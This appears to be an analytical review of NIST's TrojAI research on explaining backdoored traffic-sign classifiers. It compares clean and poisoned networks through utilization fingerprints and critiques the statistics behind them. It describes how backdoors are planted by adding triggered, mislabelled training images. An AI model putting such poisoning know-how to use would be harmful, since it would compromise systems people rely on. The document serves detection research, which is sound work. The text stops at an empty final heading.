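# Explaining backdoored neural networks by comparing clean and poisoned models at the level of nodes, subgraphs and whole graphs

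## Backdoors, computation graphs and why a clean model is needed

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual example of traffic signs, with a network that learns to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them to the training data and labels them "speed limit sign". The trained network still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so tests that use only ordinary stop signs don't reveal the backdoor. NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) points out that the attacker could then make a self-driving car run a real stop sign by putting a sticky note on it.

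An inspector may know that this network has a backdoor without knowing where it is. The extra pictures altered the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there may be millions of those. An explanation of the backdoor has to identify which parts of the network encode the link from yellow square to speed limit. Finding a part that reacts to the square is easy but proves little, because a network with no backdoor will also react to it somewhere inside. A second network, trained without the mislabelled pictures, helps to rule this out, and how far one can trust an explanation depends largely on how well that network was used.

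### Source class, target class and trigger

Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2022), in *AI Model Utilization Measurements For Finding Class Encoding Patterns*, a preprint from NIST, define a backdoor by what two networks answer. Write F for a network, x for an image and g(x) for the same image after someone has added the trigger. The source class s is the true class of the image (stop sign). The target class t is the wrong class that the attacker wants (speed limit). Then:

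- clean model: F(x) = s and F(g(x)) = s
- poisoned model: F(x) = s and F(g(x)) = t

The clean model returns the source class with or without the trigger, while the poisoned model returns the target class only when the trigger is present. "Trojan" is another word for "backdoor" in many sources, including most of NIST's.

The clean model must still read the triggered sign correctly, because a network can mistake a stop sign for a speed limit without having a backdoor. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, mention well-known cases in which small changes to the input image caused this mistake. These are adversarial examples. Someone searches a finished network for an input change that fools it, without tampering with its training. From the outside, this looks much like a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans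 in Artificial Intelligence*, add that a badly trained network that keeps confusing two signs can also pass for a poisoned one, and they report that such false alarms were a problem for backdoor detectors for years. If a clean network also misreads the triggered sign, the sticker itself is confusing, and the mistake is not evidence of a backdoor.

The function g can be almost anything. In the NIST experiments, it either adds a coloured polygon to the sign or applies an Instagram-style filter to the whole picture. A polygon changes a small patch, while a filter changes every pixel and therefore the activity of nearly every part of any network, poisoned or not. This makes it harder to tell which changes in activity belong to the backdoor.

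A trigger's effect may also depend on the class of the image. Reese and colleagues distinguish global triggers, which send images of every class to the target class, from class-conditional triggers, which work only on images of the source class. To build class-conditional triggers, NIST's team also put the trigger on training images of other classes and kept their correct labels. To fit this data, a network has to respond to the red polygon and the stop sign together, rather than learn that a red polygon always means "speed limit". Finding every part of the network that detects the polygon would therefore explain only part of the backdoor.

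### The network as a graph of operations

The networks here are mostly convolutional image classifiers. A colour photograph is input as three grids of numbers, called channels, which hold the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A convolution slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. This produces a new channel with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A convolution with 64 filters outputs 64 channels, and the numbers in them are called activations.

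Other operations sit between the convolutions. Batch normalization rescales the activations, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. Designers stack these operations into layers and the layers into blocks. In a ResNet, a widely used family of architectures, each block also has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The last operation gives every class a score, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

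Bajcsy and colleagues treat a neural network as a computation graph, in which nodes are operations and arrows show where one operation's output becomes another's input. A computation unit is one node. A subgraph is a set of nodes and the arrows that join them, such as one ResNet block. The researchers placed 286 measurement probes on the graph of ResNet101, a deep member of the ResNet family.

A unit in this sense is much larger than a neuron. The unit examined most closely in the NIST work, layer1.2.conv2, is the second convolution in the third block (blocks are numbered from zero) of the network's first group of blocks. Its output for a single image has 64 channels on a grid of 56 by 56 positions, or 200,704 numbers. Elsewhere, "neuron" usually means one channel, or even one of those numbers. A backdoor that used two of the 64 channels might appear as a faint change in the unit as a whole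 or not appear at all, and either way the unit's score would not identify the two channels. Results about units therefore do not translate directly into results about neurons, or the reverse.

The NIST work scores each unit by its utilization, which is roughly how much of the unit's possible range of output patterns a set of images produces. The argument for a clean model holds for any number measured on a unit, not just utilization.

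### Four conditions instead of two

Two networks and two kinds of input give four combinations. The table shows the answer each combination should produce for the stop sign.

| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean model** | A: "stop" | B: "stop" |
| **Poisoned model** | C: "stop" | D: "speed limit" |

The four equations that define a backdoor compare all four combinations at the network's output, and the four-way comparison extends this to each unit inside the network.

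Let A, B, C and D now stand for the measured value at some unit under each condition. Three things can move the value away from A. The trigger changes the picture, and any network will respond to that; call this effect p. The poisoned model is a different network from a different training run, so its units behave somewhat differently even on ordinary images; call this r. The remainder is the extra response that occurs only when the poisoned model meets the trigger. Call that b, for backdoor. If the effects simply add up, then

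- B = A + p
- C = A + r
- D = A + r + p + b

Adding the trigger changes the poisoned model's value by D − C, which is p + b. Adding it to the clean model's input changes the value by B − A, which is p alone. Subtract, and what remains is the part specific to the backdoor:

(D − C) − (B − A) = b

Statisticians know this quantity as an interaction, and economists use the same subtraction under the name of difference in differences.

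Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit scores A = 33, B = 30, C = 34 and D = 28. When the trigger is added to the pictures, the poisoned model's score falls by 6, from 34 to 28, and the clean model's score falls by 3, from 33 to 30, so only 3 of the 6 points are due to the backdoor. A researcher who has only the poisoned model may well attribute all 6 to the backdoor. The measurements on the poisoned model would be the same even if the clean model's score had also fallen by 6, in which case none of the drop would be due to the backdoor.

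The other pairs fail for different reasons. Comparing the two models on clean images (C with A) leaves out the trigger, so the backdoor is inactive, and any difference may come from the poisoned data or from chance variation in training. Reese and colleagues note that models trained from scratch from different random starting points ended up with very different internal weights. Showing both models the triggered images (D with B) removes the effect of the picture but keeps the difference between the networks. Comparing a poisoned model on triggered images with a clean model on clean ones (D with A) is the worst choice because it mixes all three effects, even though it looks the most natural.

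The subtraction also has limits. It assumes that effects add, which can fail when a score has a ceiling, because a unit already near its maximum cannot rise much further whatever the trigger does. It also needs the same photographs with and without the trigger, or else a change of background will be mistaken for an effect of the trigger. Finally, it discards r, part of which may be a real effect of the poisoned data, because training on mislabelled stop signs could alter how a unit handles ordinary ones. To recover that part, a researcher would have to train many clean and poisoned networks and check whether the two kinds differ more from each other than clean networks differ among themselves.

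Another limit is that a large b shows only that backdoor activity reaches a unit. Finding out whether the backdoor is located there, or would stop working without that unit, requires switching the unit off. The poisoned model gives a different answer when the trigger is present, so the last units in the graph must show some backdoor effect, and every unit downstream of where the trigger takes effect may show one too.

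Bajcsy and colleagues measured three of the four conditions: the clean model on clean images, the poisoned model on clean images and the poisoned model on triggered images. They did not measure the clean model on triggered images (condition B), and they leave other options to future work. They also acknowledge that their clean and triggered images were never matched pairs, since the background always differed. Without condition B, p cannot be estimated from their data, which matters a great deal for a trigger that recolours the entire picture.

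### TrojAI and its Round 4 models

The networks come from TrojAI, a research programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to Reese and colleagues, IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. IARPA focused on users who receive a finished model and want to check it before using it. These users often have no access to the training data and usually have no clean counterpart of the model.

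NIST built the test models and ran the contest. In each round it released one set of clean and poisoned networks for research teams to develop detectors on, and kept other sets hidden for scoring. Over the programme the test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Contestants had to classify each model as clean or poisoned. Some of the people who had planted the backdoors also worked on locating them inside the models, as a side project.

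Round 4 opened in December 2020. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced that one model could now contain several triggers and that triggers could have conditions attached. Reese and colleagues describe such conditions from across the programme, such as a polygon that works only in one part of the image or only in one colour. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the public record of the training set, lists 1,008 image classifiers, half of them poisoned. (A table in the programme's final report lists 1,007, along with 288 test models and 288 holdout models.) The training classifiers span 16 architectures and classify invented traffic signs that NIST pasted onto photographs of real roads.

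Their accuracy is above 99%, and NIST trained them to resist adversarial examples. Both properties help an explanation because a wrong answer on a triggered sign is less likely to be an ordinary mistake or a weakness the network would have had anyway.

Round 4 lacks the matched clean models needed for the four-way comparison. NIST generated a different training set for every model, with different signs and backgrounds, so no poisoned model has a clean counterpart that differs only in the poison. To address this, Bajcsy and colleagues trained 108 further networks on four fixed designs of training data, using three architectures. They trained each combination without a trigger, with a filter and with a polygon, each from three random starting points. These networks include clean counterparts, so they seem to have had the material for the missing condition B, which they could have supplied by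 running triggered images through the clean networks.

The NIST team has published this work three times. The 2022 preprint is the fullest version and describes a search for traces of the trigger at three levels: single units, subgraphs and the whole graph. *Explaining poisoned AI models* (Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues, 2025), a chapter in an Academic Press book on collaboration between humans and AI, has the same eight authors and covers the same three levels. The final report of January 2026 covers the work in one section, which is shorter than the preprint but has the same equations and the same four example networks from Round 4. The three publications count as one set of experiments, because the later versions did not test the findings again on new models.

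## Measuring how much of its capacity a computation unit uses

Bajcsy and colleagues measure a unit's utilization for a class by the variety of its responses to images of that class. They run the images through a trained network and record which of the unit's channels switch on at each place in each image. They then calculate utilization from how many different on/off patterns occur and how evenly the observations are spread across them. Utilization ranges from 0%, when the unit always produces the same pattern, to 100%, when it produces every possible pattern equally often.

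### From an image to a fingerprint

First, a software probe after each unit copies the unit's output without changing it. The output of layer1.2.conv2, for example, has 64 channels and 56 by 56 positions. At each position, the software replaces every positive number with 1 and every other number with 0, and the resulting row of 64 ones and zeros is the state at that position. One image therefore yields 3,136 states, and the 2,500 images of a class yield 7.84 million. A fully connected layer has no grid, so it yields one state per image.

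Sixty-four channels have 2^64 possible states, about 18 quintillion. No computer could hold a counter for each, so the software creates a counter only when a state first occurs. These counters form a histogram. For 2,500 ordinary images of a pedestrian-crossing stop sign, the histogram of layer1.2.conv2 contained 5,366,576 states. About 4.8 million occurred once, and only 1,750 occurred more than 100 times.

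A formula then reduces the histogram to a single utilization value. Repeating this at all 286 probes gives a list of 286 values, the class encoding. Bajcsy and colleagues stack the encodings of all classes into a table, the fingerprint of the model. For a ResNet101 that distinguishes 75 traffic signs, the fingerprint has 75 rows and 286 columns, or 21,450 numbers. Each row describes how one class passes through the whole network, and each column describes how one unit responds to all the classes. The fingerprint no longer contains the states, so finding out which patterns produced a value requires going back to the histogram.

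### Three formulas for utilization

Let k be the number of channels and n = 2^k the number of possible states. Let N be the number of observations, and q the share of the observations that fall on a particular state. Bajcsy and colleagues define utilization in three ways:

- count-based: (number of different states observed) / n
- entropy-based: H / k, where H = −Σ q log2 q
- Kullback–Leibler: Σ q log2 (q / p), where p = 1/n

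H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. It is zero when one state accounts for every observation and reaches its maximum, k bits, when all n states are equally common. Dividing H by k gives a percentage of that maximum. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the observed shares are from a reference distribution, here one in which all states are equally common. Unlike the other two measures, it is high when utilization is low.

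A unit with two channels has four possible states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose they occur with shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

- Three of the four states occur, so count-based utilization is 3/4.
- The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, so entropy-based utilization is 1.5/2 = 0.75.
- The divergence is 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.25) + 0.25 × log2(1) + 0.25 × log2(1) = 0.5 bits.

The first two values agree only by coincidence. If the shares were 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, the count-based value would still be 3/4, but the entropy-based value would fall to about 0.28.

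With a uniform reference, the divergence equals k − H, which is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 in the example, so for any one unit it gives the same information as the entropy. The difference matters when averaging over units, because the widest units dominate an average divergence. A unit with 2,048 channels can have a divergence of about 2,000 bits, while a unit with 64 channels cannot exceed 64 bits.

In practice, Bajcsy and colleagues simplify the divergence by assuming that the classes share the available states equally. With C classes, each class gets n/C states, and the score becomes k − H − log2 C, which can be negative. In the two-channel example with two classes, each class would get two states, but the class in question uses three, and the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

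The printed formulas appear to contain an error. They define q as the count of a state divided by n, the number of possible states, instead of by N, the number of observations. These values add up to 1 only when N equals n, so they are not generally a probability distribution. For example, if eight observations of the two-channel unit give counts of 4, 2, 2 and 0, dividing by n = 4 gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 2, although the same formula gives 1 as the upper limit. Reese and colleagues reprinted the definition unchanged in 2026.

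The published results fit division by N. Bajcsy and colleagues report an entropy-based value of 33% for layer1.2.conv2. With division by N, the published counts of rare and common states allow at most about 34.3%, so 33% is reasonable. Dividing by 2^64 would give around 4 in 10 trillion. The error therefore seems to be only in the notation.

### How the number of images limits the score

2,500 images are far too few to show how much of its capacity a unit uses, so a score of 33% can't mean that the unit used a third of its capacity. The calculation below is not in the NIST publications, but it uses only the dimensions they give.

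N observations can include at most N different states, so the entropy is at most log2 N. For layer1.2.conv2, N is 7.84 million and log2 N is 22.9 bits. The unit has 64 channels, so this sample size limits its measured utilization to 22.9/64, or about 36%. Bajcsy and colleagues report values between 33.0% and 33.6% for ordinary images in this unit, more than 90% of that limit. A measurement of 100% would require at least about six quadrillion images.

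The count-based value is a worse measure because it would be tiny for any sample that anyone could collect. Here it is 5.4 million divided by 18 quintillion, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Bajcsy and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate how many classes the unit could represent. They divide the number of possible states by the number of observations for one class and get 2.35 trillion traffic-sign classes, a number they call purely theoretical.

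The ceiling falls rapidly deeper in the network, because the units there have more channels and smaller grids. The table lists the ceiling for several ResNet101 convolutions, with 2,500 images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Unit | Channels | Grid | Observations | Highest possible entropy | Highest possible utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | 112 × 112 | 31.4 million | 24.9 bits | 38.9% |
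| layer1.2.conv2 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 7.84 million | 22.9 bits | 35.8% |
| layer1.2.conv3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 7.84 million | 22.9 bits | 8.9% |
| Last convolution of a layer3 block | 1,024 | 14 × 14 | 490,000 | 18.9 bits | 1.8% |
| Last convolution of a layer4 block | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | 122,500 | 16.9 bits | 0.8% |

Bajcsy and colleagues found average utilizations between 0.5% and 30%, with the higher values before layer3. The ceilings alone would produce much the same pattern, since a deep unit with 2,048 channels has to score below 1% even if every position of every image gives a new state. The pattern therefore doesn't show that early units are heavily used and deep ones mostly unused, or that an attacker could hide a backdoor in the spare capacity.

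The entropy H equals log2 N minus the average, over all observations, of log2 of the number of times that observation's state occurs. The first term depends only on the sample size. The second is a penalty for repetition, and it is the only part that depends on the network and the images. At 33% utilization, layer1.2.conv2 has an entropy of 21.1 bits, so the penalty is about 1.8 bits and a typical observation shares its state with two or three others. A fall of one percentage point in this unit's utilization is a loss of 0.64 bits, which corresponds to an increase of more than half in the typical number of repeats. Small differences in utilization can therefore reflect real changes in how the unit responds, but they don't measure changes in the fraction of capacity used, and they are comparable only when the number of images and the grid are the same.

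Bajcsy and colleagues provide a further check without presenting it as one. To save computing time, they measured the average divergence on smaller samples and fitted a curve to the results:

average divergence = 488.61 − 1.314 × ln(number of images)

If every additional observation gave a new state, the entropy would grow by 1/ln 2, or 1.443, for each unit of ln(number of images), and the divergence would fall at the same rate. The fitted slope is 91% of this, so doubling the number of images adds about 0.91 bits of entropy out of a possible 1. The fit is practically perfect from 375 to 2,500 images, whereas the curve would have started to flatten if 2,500 images had been enough to reveal the true distribution of states.

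Most of the score comes from the channel count, which explains the constant in the formula. The 104 convolutions of a ResNet101 have about 506 channels on average, and their average divergence at 2,500 images is about 478 bits.

### The three properties that the NIST team checked

Bajcsy and colleagues argue that, under a sensible measure, average utilization should not fall when one uses more images, when the network has to distinguish more classes, or when the network has less capacity. They tested each condition with the average divergence and found the expected trend in all three cases, using more images of five traffic-sign classes, more classes in a WideResNet50 (a ResNet with wider layers), and smaller members of the ResNet family.

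These checks show that the software behaves as intended, but they are weak evidence that the score reveals how a network stores its classes, because a measure unrelated to traffic signs would also have passed all three. The sample-size effect guarantees a rise with more images. The simplified divergence contains the term − log2 C, so doubling the number of classes lowers it by exactly one bit even if no state changes. Capacity affects the divergence through k. The convolutions of a ResNet18 have 240 channels on average and those of a ResNet50 about 500, so the average divergence would differ by more than 200 bits between them, while the entropies can differ by a couple of dozen bits at most.

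### Why scores are comparable across networks

The earlier comparison of clean and poisoned models is difficult when the two networks start from different random weights, because their channels have no common order. If channel 5 responds to red edges in one network, channel 40 may do so in the other. Comparing weights or activations channel by channel will therefore show large differences even where the networks do the same thing.

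Entropy avoids this because reordering a unit's channels only relabels its states. Two observations have the same state after the reordering exactly when they had the same state before, so the histogram has the same counts under new labels. In the two-channel example, swapping the channels turns 01 into 10 and 10 into 01. The shares are still 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the entropy is still 1.5 bits.

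Scale makes no difference either. Multiplying a channel's output by three and dividing the next layer's corresponding weights by three leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged. The state also stays the same, because a positive factor does not change whether a number is above zero. Methods that look for backdoors in the weights have to handle both kinds of variation in some other way.

The invariance has limits. Adding a constant to a channel or mixing two channels can push values across zero and change the states. Adding a duplicate channel leaves the entropy unchanged but raises k, which lowers the percentage. Networks from separate training runs also differ in more than the order and scale of their channels, so their scores still vary.

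Because utilization ignores the labels of the states, two classes can have the same utilization at a unit without sharing any states. A backdoor that replaced one set of states with another of the same size and evenness would not change the score. Detecting that change requires comparing the states themselves. This works within one network, where channel 5 is always channel 5, but comparing two networks requires first finding out which channels correspond.

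### What the cut at zero discards

After the cut, activations of 0.01 and 100 both become 1. A channel that is weakly active on ordinary stop signs and extremely active on stop signs with a yellow square would contribute the same value to the state in both cases. A backdoor could work this way, with a few channels that are already on and become much stronger when the trigger appears. The unit's utilization would not change, although later units might show the effect.

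Bajcsy and colleagues justify the threshold of zero by noting that networks usually centre their input data on zero and that most activation functions also have their turning point there. This argument is good for a ReLU, which blocks values at or below zero. It is weaker for the convolutions in a ResNet, because the batch normalization after each convolution shifts and rescales the values before they reach the ReLU. A value that is positive after the convolution may be negative after the shift, or the reverse. The states at layer1.2.conv2 therefore record a threshold that the network doesn't apply. The states at the batch normalization that follows exactly match what passes through the next ReLU. Probes before and after that ReLU therefore measure the same thing twice, so the 286 values in a class encoding are not 286 independent pieces of evidence.

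Pooling all positions into one histogram also discards where in the image each state occurred, which makes small triggers hard to detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a polygon affects 2% of the positions in layer1.2.conv2 and produces the same new state at all of them. The entropy falls by about 0.3 bits, and the score by about half a percentage point. If the polygon instead produced a different new state at each of those positions, the score would rise slightly. A filter affects all positions and can change the score much more.

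### What the measurement costs

For one ResNet101 and 2,500 images, Bajcsy and colleagues report that the computation took an average of 24.46 minutes with all 286 probes, or 0.587 seconds per image. They put the memory requirement at up to 140.6 GB. This is probably an estimate, because it exactly matches their worst-case formula, which multiplies the number of images by the number of probes and by 196,608 bytes. That is the size of a 256 by 256 colour image, which they use in place of the size of the largest output. Reese and colleagues, however, later describe 140.6 GB as the amount the computation reached. The machine had 264 GB of memory, and the team could process at most four classes, or 10,000 images, together.

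A fingerprint needs this for every class. In a separate timing, fingerprinting a ResNet101 with 40 traffic-sign classes took 6.5 hours. At that rate, a single machine would need about nine months to fingerprint all 1,008 training models of Round 4. Many of them are smaller, but the computing time still helps to explain why the published analysis covers only a few networks in detail.

Using fewer probes or fewer images reduces the running time. The full set of probes took 868 seconds in the team's test, compared with 280 for probes on all 104 convolutions and 81 for a single probe on the layer3 block. With 15% of the images, the 40-class fingerprint took 0.9 hours. But a smaller sample also lowers the ceiling, from 35.8% to 31.5% in layer1.2.conv2, so values from a reduced sample cannot be compared with values from a full one. The fitted curve corrects the average over all units but not the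 values for individual units, which an explanation of a backdoor needs.

### Neural efficiency, the origin of the measure

Schaub and Hotaling (2020) introduced the entropy-based formula in *Assessing Intelligence in Artificial Neural Networks* to help find networks that are small but still accurate, not to study backdoors. They were inspired by a 1990s hypothesis from psychology that intelligent people solve a task with less brain activity. One of the studies behind it found that people with high intelligence scored better at Tetris while their brains used less energy. Schaub and Hotaling defined the neural efficiency of a layer as the entropy of its states divided by its number of neurons, which is H / k.

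They trained more than 28,000 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, varying the number of neurons in each layer, mostly between 2 and 1,024. Efficiency generally fell as layers grew. They also combined efficiency and accuracy into a single score. The convolutional network with the best score had 1,392 parameters and correctly classified 96.84% of the test digits, compared with 99.16% for a network with 43 million parameters.

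In the experiment closest to backdoors, Schaub and Hotaling gave 75% of the training digits a random label and trained both kinds of network on them. A small, efficient network still classified 92.51% of the test digits correctly, compared with 44.24% for the largest one. They argue that a large network has enough spare states to memorize each mislabelled image separately, while a small one has to learn the general rule. A network also learns a backdoor from mislabelled images, but a backdoor's trigger is a consistent pattern, which random labels lack, so this result does not show that a small network would resist a backdoor.

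Schaub and Hotaling had already run into the sample-size limit. Their largest fully connected layers showed only 60,000 states, one for each training image, and they concluded that the entropy of such a layer could not go any higher. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, this limits efficiency to about 1.5%. They also doubted that uniform use of all states is the right ideal, since some states might naturally be far more common than others. They warned that unequal class sizes would distort the measure and thought the method impractical for large networks. *Ps and Qs* (2021), which applied neural efficiency to pruned, low-precision networks, reports that the measure does not directly correlate with network performance.

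### Backdoors in networks small enough to watch

Schaub then worked on backdoors with two of the NIST researchers. In *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations*, Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2021) extended TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors train a tiny network to separate orange dots from blue ones. They simulated a backdoor as a patch of dots with the wrong colour, such as a few orange dots in the middle of the blue area. A dot's location serves as the trigger, so nothing is added to the input. They built nine such patches, which differed in size, shape, number and position. Reese and colleagues retell this work in the TrojAI final report, in wording close to that of an earlier preprint, *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks* (2020).

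They hypothesised that a poisoned network would use more states than a clean one, because it has to encode an additional rule. They trained one network on dots without the patch and another on dots with it, then ran dots without the patch through both. This sets condition C against condition A in the four-way comparison. They measured the simplified divergence for each layer and each colour. Here the formula correctly divides the counts by the number of points in the class.

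Retraining networks from new random starting weights shows how much two training runs differ by chance. The divergence varied with a standard deviation of about 0.46 bits on average, while drawing new data points from the same distribution changed it by only about 0.1 bits.

For each of two orange patches in the blue area, the network trained with the patch had a lower divergence for blue than the network trained without it, by more than 0.454 bits in every layer, and a higher divergence for orange, by more than 0.702 bits. This means it spread the blue dots over more states and the orange dots over fewer. Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski interpret this combination as the sign of a backdoor that turns blue into orange. The larger patch was 2.25 times the size of the smaller, and the differences were 2.24 times as large for orange and 2.37 times as large for blue.

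The hypothesis thus held for only one of the two colours. The close match between patch size and effect size is encouraging, but it comes from only two patches, and the differences are not large compared with the effect of retraining. If each network's score has a standard deviation of 0.46, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of about 0.65. The smallest blue difference is within one standard deviation, and the smallest orange difference is just outside it.

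In a harder pattern, the dots formed two spirals, and the patches lay in both colours, four regions in all. The measured differences were only around 0.03 bits, far smaller than those caused by retraining and smaller even than those caused by drawing new dots. The team inferred that the backdoor was probably in both classes, although a clean network would be just as likely to produce such numbers. They also found that information about the classes was spread over several layers and that the last layers held less information about the patches, so they recommended comparing all layers at once.

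These networks had eight nodes per layer, which gives 256 possible states, so a few hundred dots could in principle reach all of them. The score of such a layer depends on what the network has learned. Layer1.2.conv2 has 2^64 possible states, far more than the number of images, so the number of images limits its score. A rule about poisoned networks that holds for 256 states may not hold for 2^64.

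## What clean and poisoned traffic-sign models showed at three levels

Bajcsy and colleagues looked for traces of a trigger in the fingerprints of whole models, in groups of connected units and in the states of a single unit. They found differences between clean and poisoned conditions at every level, but the colours in the images could have produced each difference without a backdoor. The team did not take the measurement that would distinguish the two explanations.

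### Four contest models and 108 models built for the study

For the whole graph, the team used four ResNet101 models from the holdout set of Round 4. Each model distinguishes 17 invented traffic signs. Reese and colleagues list their triggers:

| Model | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 142 (clean) | none | none |
| 235 (poisoned) | Kelvin filter | none |
| 150 (poisoned) | Gotham filter | Lomo filter |
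| 250 (poisoned) | dark red polygon with nine sides | turquoise polygon with four sides |

Kelvin, Gotham and Lomo are Instagram-style photo filters. Kelvin reduces a picture's colours to earth tones (green, brown and orange) and makes neighbouring colours more alike.

Three of the four models have a backdoor, and each backdoor is different. Only one model has a backdoor with polygon triggers, so any result that seems specific to those triggers comes from a single network.

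For the other two levels, the team used its own 108 networks, 36 clean and 72 poisoned. The clean and poisoned versions learned the same signs, and the four training designs have 75 or 95 classes of sign. The team trained every version from three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.

Within one design, class 25 is the same sign in every network, so a researcher can compare its encoding in a clean ResNet101 with its encoding in a poisoned one, unit by unit. Comparing the three seeds shows how much the encoding varies by chance, though three seeds give only a rough estimate.

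### The whole graph: values that only the poisoned models had

Each Round 4 model learned its own signs, so row 5 of one fingerprint and row 5 of another describe unrelated signs, and subtracting the fingerprints would be meaningless. Bajcsy and colleagues instead pooled all the values in each fingerprint and compared their distributions. With 17 classes and 286 probes, each fingerprint has 4,862 values.

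The four distributions were much the same overall. But the team found some ranges of utilization in which all three poisoned models had values and the clean model had none:

| Range | Models | Units that produced the values |
|---|---|---|
| 16.0–18.0% and 18.5–19.0% | all three poisoned models | conv1, bn1, ReLU, maxpool |
| 29.5–31.5% | all three poisoned models | layer1.2.conv2, layer1.2.bn2 |
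| 29.5–31.5% | the polygon model only | also layer1.1.conv2, layer1.1.bn2 |

The units in the first row are the first four operations in the network: a convolution, the batch normalization after it, a ReLU and a max pooling. The others are convolutions and batch normalizations in the first group of blocks. Reese and colleagues conclude that one can explain the difference between clean and poisoned classes by concentrating on these units and ignoring most of the graph.

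This would be a useful shortcut if it held for other models, but four models are too few to establish that it does. Even if poisoning had no effect on utilization, four networks that had learned different signs would have somewhat different distributions, and a close look would turn up ranges in which three of them had values and the fourth had none. The fourth would be the clean model about a quarter of the time, so comparing one clean model with three poisoned ones cannot lower the probability of a coincidence below 1 in 4, however wide the gaps are. With three clean and three poisoned models, there are 20 ways to choose which three to call clean, so a perfect separation in a direction predicted beforehand would have a 1 in 20 probability of occurring by chance.

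Even 1 in 4 is generous, because the team chose the ranges after seeing the data. The three ranges are also not three separate pieces of evidence. The output of conv1 passes through bn1, the ReLU and maxpool in turn, so a change in conv1 will normally appear in all four. The probes after bn1 and the ReLU even record identical states. Similarly, layer1.2.conv2 and layer1.2.bn2 are neighbours.

The location of the affected units near the input does not show that triggers act there, because high utilization values can hardly occur anywhere else. As the previous section showed, the number of images and the number of channels limit the score. With 2,500 images per class, a convolution with 128 channels cannot exceed about 18%. ResNet101 has convolutions with 64 channels only at its very beginning and in its first group of blocks, so any convolution with a value above 18% must be there, whether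 the model is clean or poisoned. (This calculation, like the others below that use the ceiling, is not in the NIST publications.) Searching the high values for gaps will therefore always lead to the early layers, even if the backdoor takes effect much deeper in the network.

Utilization in the early units also depends heavily on what the photographs show. A value of 17% in conv1 is an entropy of 10.9 bits, while 2,500 images would allow up to 24.9 bits. The difference of 14 bits is due to repetition, as a typical observation shares its state with roughly 16,000 others. Each conv1 filter covers only 7 by 7 pixels, and many patches of that size in a street scene contain only sky, road or wall. Utilization in conv1 therefore largely measures how varied the photographs are.

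The photographs varied from model to model. Reese and colleagues report that the four models' signs were placed on random backgrounds from three collections of road and city scenes. NIST's *image classification aug2020*, which documents an earlier round of the contest, lists the source of the backgrounds among the factors the designers recorded but did not control. The signs also differed in colour. Bajcsy and colleagues show that colour differences between clean signs alter the utilization of maxpool, layer1.2.conv2 and layer1.2.bn2, three of the six units that distinguish all the poisoned models from the clean one.

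This experiment compares condition C with condition A of the four-way comparison, so the backdoor is inactive throughout. Because the signs are not the same, differences could come from the pictures, poisoned training or chance. The 108 networks would allow a much better test, since clean and poisoned networks of the same design share their signs and there are three seeds of each.

### Subgraphs: patterns that people can see but programs struggle to find

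A list of 286 numbers is hard to read, so Reese and colleagues drew the computation graph and coloured each unit by its utilization, from dark blue for 1% to dark red for 31%. They then looked for sequences of colours that recurred across groups of connected units, and found three. They hoped that a subgraph might correspond to a recognisable part of the image, such as the shape of a traffic sign, but they present this as an assumption and none of the experiments tests it.

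Bajcsy and colleagues searched by eye because automating the search leads to a hard problem called subgraph isomorphism, deciding whether a small graph occurs inside a larger one. The direct method tries every way of matching the nodes of the small graph to nodes of the large one, which is about 3 × 10^24 ways for a pattern of 10 nodes in a graph of 286. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on all large graphs, and most experts doubt that there is one. Discovering patterns is harder than checking for a known one, because the program has to work out what the small graph is as well as where it occurs.

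This obstacle is smaller for two ResNet101 models. Their units correspond by name, so a program can compare layer1.2 in the clean network with layer1.2 in the poisoned one without searching for a match. Most of a ResNet101 is also a chain of 33 similar blocks, which leaves far fewer places to look than in an arbitrary graph. The difficulty becomes serious when the architectures differ, as they do among the 16 in Round 4, or when the pattern could be any group of units. A program would then also need a rule for when two utilization values are close enough to count as the same colour.

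A person looking at coloured graphs has no such rule, so a second person might draw the boundaries of the patterns elsewhere. In 2026, Reese and colleagues still named the visual analysis of subgraphs as the limitation of the work and left replacing it to future work. Bajcsy and colleagues also say they did not run randomization tests. Such a test scrambles something the pattern should depend on, such as the labels or the weights, and checks whether the pattern disappears. If it stays, it had little to do with what the network learned.

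The patterns recurred for signs that look alike and in networks trained from different seeds, so they are not accidents of one training run. But the architecture probably accounts for much of this stability. Each block in the first group contains convolutions with 64, 64 and 256 channels, and at 2,500 images their ceilings are 35.8%, 35.8% and 8.9%. Almost any images and weights should therefore produce two warm colours followed by a cold one. An untrained, randomly initialized network would be a good control, because a pattern that also appears there cannot describe how the network encodes traffic signs.

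#### What the Kelvin filter changed

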